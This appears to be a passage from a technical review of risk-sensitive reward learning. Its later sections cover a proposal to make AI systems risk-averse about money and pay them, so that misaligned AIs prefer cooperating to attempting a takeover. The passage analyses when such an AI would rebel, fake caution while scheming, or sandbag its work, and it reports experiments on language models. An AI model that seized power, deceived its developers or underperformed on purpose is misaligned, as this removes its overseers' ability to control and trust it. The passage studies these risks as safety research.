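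1/(1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B)))),

where V is normally the sum of the rewards or, if the result is uncertain, its average. If people don't judge uncertain results by their average, the fitted reward can be wrong.

Most comparisons are between two finished results, so they contain no information about raters' attitudes to risk. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) notes that when nothing in a task is random, every increasing utility has the same optimal policies. The distances between fitted rewards come from how consistently people choose. Suppose 73% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 99.9% prefer B to a disastrous answer C. The fitted reward for A is then about 1 above that for B, and the reward for C is about 6.9 below it. An agent that maximises the average reward would give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C with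 up to a 13% chance of C. If only one rater in a million chose C over B, the agent would still accept a chance of almost 7%. No rater has approved either gamble, so Knox and colleagues' test is at least as useful for a learned reward as for a handwritten one.

Showing people actual gambles supplies the missing information but raises another problem. According to *cumulative prospect theory*, a model of how people actually choose, people give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and give rare extreme results more weight than their probabilities. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this model in which, at its strongest setting, a 1% chance of the worst result counts as about 12%.

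A learner that assumes people maximize average reward can explain their caution about a 1% risk only by making the penalty for the bad result about twelve times as large. This larger penalty reproduces their choices about 1% risks. But the same people treat a 50% risk as if it were about 43%, so the learned reward overstates their aversion to that risk roughly thirteenfold. If the learner instead fits its reward to choices about 50% risks, it understates their aversion to 1% risks by the same factor.

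Tung and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot moves among pedestrians. Each possible move leads to a spread of outcomes, some with collisions, and simulated users compare the moves. When the users followed prospect theory, a learner that estimated their risk attitudes along with the reward chose clearly better moves in new scenes than one that assumed they judged each move by its average outcome. When the users did judge by averages, the simpler learner did better because the other had more to estimate from the same data. In the first case, the simulated users followed the same model that was built into the successful learner. The experiment therefore shows that wrongly assuming people judge by averages leads to worse moves, but not how far real people depart from judging that way.

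There is some direct evidence that people take past rewards into account. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step task with money as the reward, depending on the state, the step and the amount collected so far. Ten changed their choice depending on the amount collected. The group was small and unusual, the questions were hypothetical, and some of the variation may be carelessness or indifference. But the result is what one would expect from people who would give up a sure €50 for a chance of €150 if they had €1,000, but not if they had nothing. No per-step reward on the original state can make that behaviour the only optimal policy.

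Lazzati and Metelli therefore describe the task with a reward and the attitude to risk with a separate utility function f. Their algorithms take the reward as known and look for an f that explains the observed choices, but usually many functions do. Suppose someone in the two-payment game plays safe after a 0 and takes the risk after a 2. The square root explains this, and so does a utility of 0 for a total of 0, 1 for totals from 1 to 3, and 2 for a total of 5. If the same person had to choose between a sure 3 and a fair coin between 1 and 5, they would take the sure 3 under the square root and the coin under the other utility. Lazzati and Metelli prove that observing a single task can leave this kind of ambiguity, and that observing enough different tasks can remove it.

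A developer may not want the agent to copy people's attitude to risk, particularly if it comes from misjudging small probabilities. Ni and Lai learn the reward from comparisons of finished episodes, and the developer chooses the level of CVaR separately. This separation is sensible, but it only lets the developer set how much weight the worst episodes receive. How bad those episodes are is still measured by the fitted reward, whose scale depends on how consistent the raters' choices were.

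The part of an episode that people see also matters. Many systems show people short clips and assume that they prefer the clip with the larger *partial return*, the sum of its rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) compares this assumption with two others. Under the *regret* model, people judge how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. Under the *change-in-expected-return* model, they judge how much the agent's prospects improved during the clip, including any improvement due to luck.

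Suppose two clips show the second step of the two-payment game. In one, the agent plays safe and gets 1, and in the other it gambles and gets 0. Partial return is higher for the safe clip (1 versus 0), and so is the change in expected return (−0.2 versus −1.2). Regret favours the failed gamble, because gambling was the better decision on average. All three measures define what counts as good by the mean, and none can represent a rater who wants a total of 3 and would need to know the first payment before judging either clip.

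*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of whole episodes instead of the partial-return model, because that model's predictions do not match people's judgements. This makes it harder to work out which steps made an episode good. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for a designer who cares about totals, since a rater who sees a clip without its history cannot see the total they should judge.

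Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead change the raters to fit the model. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret, or training them to use it, brought their choices close to the corresponding model. Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller effect, which was significant only in some settings. When people had to apply their training in a new task, they followed neither model, possibly because they were tired. The researchers did not study risk aversion, but they suggest that similar methods might work for it. They also note that most feedback on language models concerns single responses, where the different models of preference largely coincide. These models of preference will diverge more as developers collect feedback on longer tasks.

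### Choosing a device

The designer should settle the objective first, then choose the simplest device that can express it. If every stage must be acceptable on its own, the designer needs a nested measure, which the table leaves out. The stock works only if the agent can still observe its rewards after deployment.

| What the designer wants | Device | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| A high average, or few events that the state shows, such as crashes | Plain per-step reward | Which gambles the penalty accepts |
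| The same caution whatever the agent has collected | Exponential recursion | λ depends on the units, and discounting makes the caution fade |
| A total above a target, close to a target, or with a high E[√G] | Stock in the state, with the change in utility as the reward | Averaged, clipped or shaped payments must not enter the stock |
| The best CVaR, quantile, or mean minus a multiple of variance | Stock, with an outer search over its starting value or the target | The agent must keep the chosen starting value for the whole episode |
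| A score that is hard to split into steps, or that covers several attempts, such as pass@k | Training on whole episodes or groups of attempts | The policy may need memory, and training must not discard the successes |

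## Training AI systems to be risk-averse as a safety measure

The methods described so far make an agent cautious about its total training reward. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, instead proposes applying exponential utility to an AI system's own resources, such as money and computing time. It argues that developers should train AI systems to value extra resources less the more they have, and should then pay them.

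The worry is about *misaligned* systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and expects its developers to shut it down if they find out. It has little to lose by trying to seize power, even if it will probably fail. Paying it a salary that it may spend on paperclips would give it something to lose. But if it values resources linearly and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing everything, only an offer of more than half of everything would deter it.

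### The price of cooperation

Forethought recommends the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. This is exponential utility plus a constant, with α in place of λ. It is 0 at a wealth of 0 and stays below 1 however rich the AI becomes.

Let α = 0.01. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning unlimited resources and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing, so its expected utility is 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will keep their promise to pay it x dollars. It prefers to cooperate if

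0.51 · (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which is true once x reaches about $394. In general, if the AI expects payment with probability p and a successful rebellion with probability q, the payment has to exceed

(1/α) · ln(p/(p − q)).

If the AI were 90% sure of payment, $82 would be enough. The formula has a solution only if p is greater than q. At a 10% annual discount rate, a present value of $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

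A much smaller α would also work. With α = 0.000001, the necessary payment is $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be worthwhile for a very capable system. But a much larger α would backfire. An AI choosing between a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating and a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10 would steal if α were above about 0.07.

### Why constant absolute risk aversion

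Exponential utility has an upper limit, so no prize is large enough to make up for a lower chance of winning it. Square-root utility has no such limit, so in the example above, an AI with that utility would demand 96% of whatever the rebellion could win, barely less than the 98% a risk-neutral AI would demand.

An AI with exponential utility does not become bolder as it gets richer, because past gains don't affect its choices. Trainers can also tell which choice is correct without knowing how much the AI owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts the money of other copies of itself as its own. Forethought notes that no other kind of risk aversion has this property.

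Another concern is that a sophisticated AI might reason its way out of being risk-averse. Exponential utility satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so nobody can exploit the AI with a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leave it worse off for certain. The certainty equivalents of independent gambles also add up under exponential utility, which answers the common argument that someone who declines a favourable gamble once should accept a thousand of them. At λ = 0.5, the risky action in the two-payment game is worth 0.74 and the safe one 1, so a thousand of each are worth 740 and 1,000, and the AI still prefers the safe action.

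Forethought concedes that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise, but sees no reason why an AI's attitude to risk must seem sensible to people. When the prizes are large, an AI with this preference nearly maximises its chance of gaining at least a few hundred dollars, much as it would under a threshold objective, except that the threshold rises with its wealth.

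### Rewarding choices and paying for outcomes

Most work on risk-averse training has a different aim. For example, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a language model cautious about its training reward and lets users adjust how cautious it is. A model trained this way could still be risk-neutral about money.

Forethought lists several familiar techniques for making an AI risk-averse about resources. Developers can describe risk aversion in the document that sets out how the model should behave, fine-tune the model on texts that portray AIs as risk-averse, or train it on hypothetical choices. They can also add a *steering vector*, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs.

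A more ambitious method, *Resource Lottery Training*, uses real prizes. The trainer might offer $4 for sure or a 50% chance of $10, work out which option has the higher expected utility, and reward the AI for choosing it. The AI then receives any money from its choice and may spend it. The limit on per-step rewards doesn't prevent this training, because the trainer already knows the right choice and past winnings don't change it, so an ordinary per-step reward of 1 for each right choice is enough.

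Rewarding each *outcome* with 1 − exp(−αx), where x is the prize, works less well. With α = 0.01, a sure $40 earns a reward of 0.330, and a coin flip for $100 earns 0.316 on average. A single flip earns either 0 or 0.632, so the AI may need hundreds of trials to learn that the sure $40 is better. Like other curved per-step rewards, it also favours prizes that come in instalments.

Small prizes reveal little about an AI's attitude to risk. At α = 0.01, the intended AI values a coin flip for $10 at $4.88, so it would prefer the flip to a sure $4, just as a risk-neutral AI would. Their choices differ only when the sure amount is between $4.88 and $5. For a $100 flip, that range is $38 to $50, which makes training much easier. At α = 0.000001, a comparable test would need a prize of about $1 million.

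The other ambitious method, *Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, reverses the construction with the stock. There, the payments were given and the designer set each reward equal to the change in utility. Here, the training rewards stay as they are and the developer chooses payments that satisfy

u(Aₜ) − u(Aₜ₋₁) = β · γᵗ⁻¹ · rₜ,

where Aₜ is the AI's wealth after step t, rₜ is the training reward and β is a fixed scale. The left side telescopes, so the final utility is βG plus a constant, and expected return ranks all policies exactly as expected utility does. This is consistent with the limit on per-step rewards because each payment depends on the running total, and the AI sees its payments.

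For example, with α = 0.01, β = 0.1, no discounting and a starting wealth of 0, a first reward of 1 pays the AI $10.54, a second pays $11.78 and a ninth pays $69.31. A tenth would require an infinite payment, so the developer has to limit the rewards or choose a smaller β.

This method can't distinguish an AI with the intended utility from one that ignores the money and cares only about reward, because the rewards are the same as before and both AIs do equally well in training. Training selects only against AIs that care about the money in some other way, such as linearly. If the return has only two possible values, training can't select against those AIs either, because every AI that wants more money maximises its chance of the higher payment. For pass-or-fail tasks, Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success.

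### Reasons for cautious optimism

Training can go wrong because developers reward the wrong behaviour, or because the AI learns a different goal that happens to fit the rewards. Forethought argues that both problems are less serious when training for risk aversion. Developers can work out which gamble the AI should take with a short calculation, whereas it is hard to judge whether millions of lines of code follow the user's instructions. Training also doesn't have to produce one exact goal, since even an AI that wants only paperclips can be safe to deal with if it is risk-averse enough.

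The utility function is simple, so an AI may learn it early. Forethought cites an experiment in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as risk-averse. Early learning matters because an AI that understands its situation and has long-term goals might *scheme*, which means faking good behaviour until it can safely stop. Developers might be able to instil caution in an AI before it reaches that stage.

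The proposal trains AIs to be risk-averse about real resources because an AI that is risk-averse about a made-up score might still value paperclips linearly. Money can buy almost anything, so Forethought conjectures that training an AI to be risk-averse about money also shapes how it values whatever it would buy.

### Experiments on language models

Language models already have attitudes to risk without this kind of training. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that tuning them to be helpful, harmless and honest makes them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduces its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of people, both when the odds were stated and when they had to be inferred from experience. The second case is closer to a rebellion,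 because the AI would not be told its chances of success.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal most directly in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it astronomically large hypothetical prizes.

| Training | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
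|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Worked answers | about 70% |
| Worked answers, some with tied options | about 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Steering vector | 39% |

The caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and four other models showed similar effects. But even the best versions took the risky option about three times in ten, which Zhang and colleagues conclude is too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe. They also trained a model to score answers, and it ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, so recognising the right reasoning is apparently much easier than producing it.

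In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing a character to models instead of showing them examples. They wrote twelve versions of a *constitution*, a short first-person text with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and the utility function with α = 0.01. Each model then answered 960 open-ended questions about uncertain decisions and learned to respond like a copy of itself that had the constitution in its prompt. The table shows how often the models made the intended choice, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

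| Model | Before training | After training | Constitution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% |

These figures are for the best of twelve constitutions for each model. Dhoot and colleagues chose it by its score on the same test, so the figures are somewhat inflated. The gain was sometimes smaller at the largest stakes. For Qwen3.5-9B, the best constitution raised the score from 45% to 57% at medium stakes, but only from 41% to 44% at astronomical stakes.

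Gemma-4-31B's high score partly reflects a general preference for safe options. It did worse than before on a test for excessive caution under all twelve constitutions. When the gambles were close to indifference, the best-scoring version answered without calculating and was too cautious every time. It had apparently learned to avoid gambles without learning how much caution the utility function implies.

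Training on a character can carry over better to new kinds of question than training on answers. Dhoot and colleagues changed the test to include tasks such as dividing a budget or acting through a software tool. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on answers in the original format. On the Gemma models, training on answers worked at least as well. General knowledge scores hardly changed, but all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

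### Objections and replies

The experiments used imaginary money and models that were small compared with the leading systems. They measured only stated choices between gambles, and a model might choose differently if it had a real chance to seize power. The most serious objection is therefore that the trained caution may not generalise. Forethought replies that every alignment method faces this problem, and suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. It adds that even a loose tendency to prefer a likely salary to an unlikely victory would give some protection. Critics doubt that caution would generalise in an AI that is already badly misaligned, since it might fake caution during training. The experiments did not test models known to be scheming, so they cannot settle this.

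Another objection is that payment may not deter **systems that are confident of success**. An AI that is certain of an $800 payment has a utility of 0.9997, so it rebels only if it is more than 99.97% sure of winning. But if it is only 90% sure that the developers will pay, it rebels whenever its chance of winning is above 90%, however much they offer. Deterrence therefore depends mainly on how much the AI trusts the promise. For the same reason, an outsider whom the AI trusts less than its developers may be unable to bribe it, however much the outsider offers.

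Forethought accepts that payment may not restrain extremely powerful systems, but hopes developers can pay earlier, weaker ones to reveal their goals and help make later systems safe. Some critics would rather leave AIs risk-neutral. They argue that risk-neutral AIs would attempt a takeover while it is still likely to fail, and that a failed attempt would convince governments more than a paid confession would. Supporters of the proposal answer that the attempt might succeed. That seems a poor risk to take if developers can get useful evidence by paying for it.

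Exponential utility could make an AI too cautious because it falls steeply when wealth is negative. At α = 0.01, a wealth of −$2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, while no gain from zero wealth can add more than 1. An AI with no wealth would therefore refuse any prize that came with a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. If the AI applied the same kind of utility to the state of the world, it might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

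Forethought replies that the AI could spend its pay on making a catastrophe less bad, which it would value almost as much as preventing one. If it is 90% sure that it could still receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe, it will tolerate instructions that make one about ten times as likely. It would have to be 99.9% sure to tolerate a thousandfold increase, so the problem remains when the initial risk is very low. Forethought advises against giving such an AI the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

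The proposal might also make AIs less useful, since many valuable projects are risky. Forethought answers that an AI that is cautious with its own money can still take risks with its employer's if its pay rewards doing so, as hedge fund traders' pay does. Payment might also get a misaligned AI to do good work where it would otherwise do badly on purpose. If solving a safety problem would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, but a risk-averse one with α = 0.01 would do it for about $2. If nobody can judge the work yet, developers can promise to pay later, though a five-year delay raises the $394 payment in the main example to about $633.

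It is less clear that caution will stay confined to the AI's own money. Ouyang and colleagues found that the caution produced by ordinary alignment tuning also affects economic forecasts, and they warn that it can discourage valuable risk-taking. In their constitutions, Dhoot and colleagues told the models to follow a user's preferences when handling the user's money. Even so, with the best constitution for Qwen3.5-9B, choices made with a user's money matched the AI's own risk-averse target 55% of the time, up from 45%.
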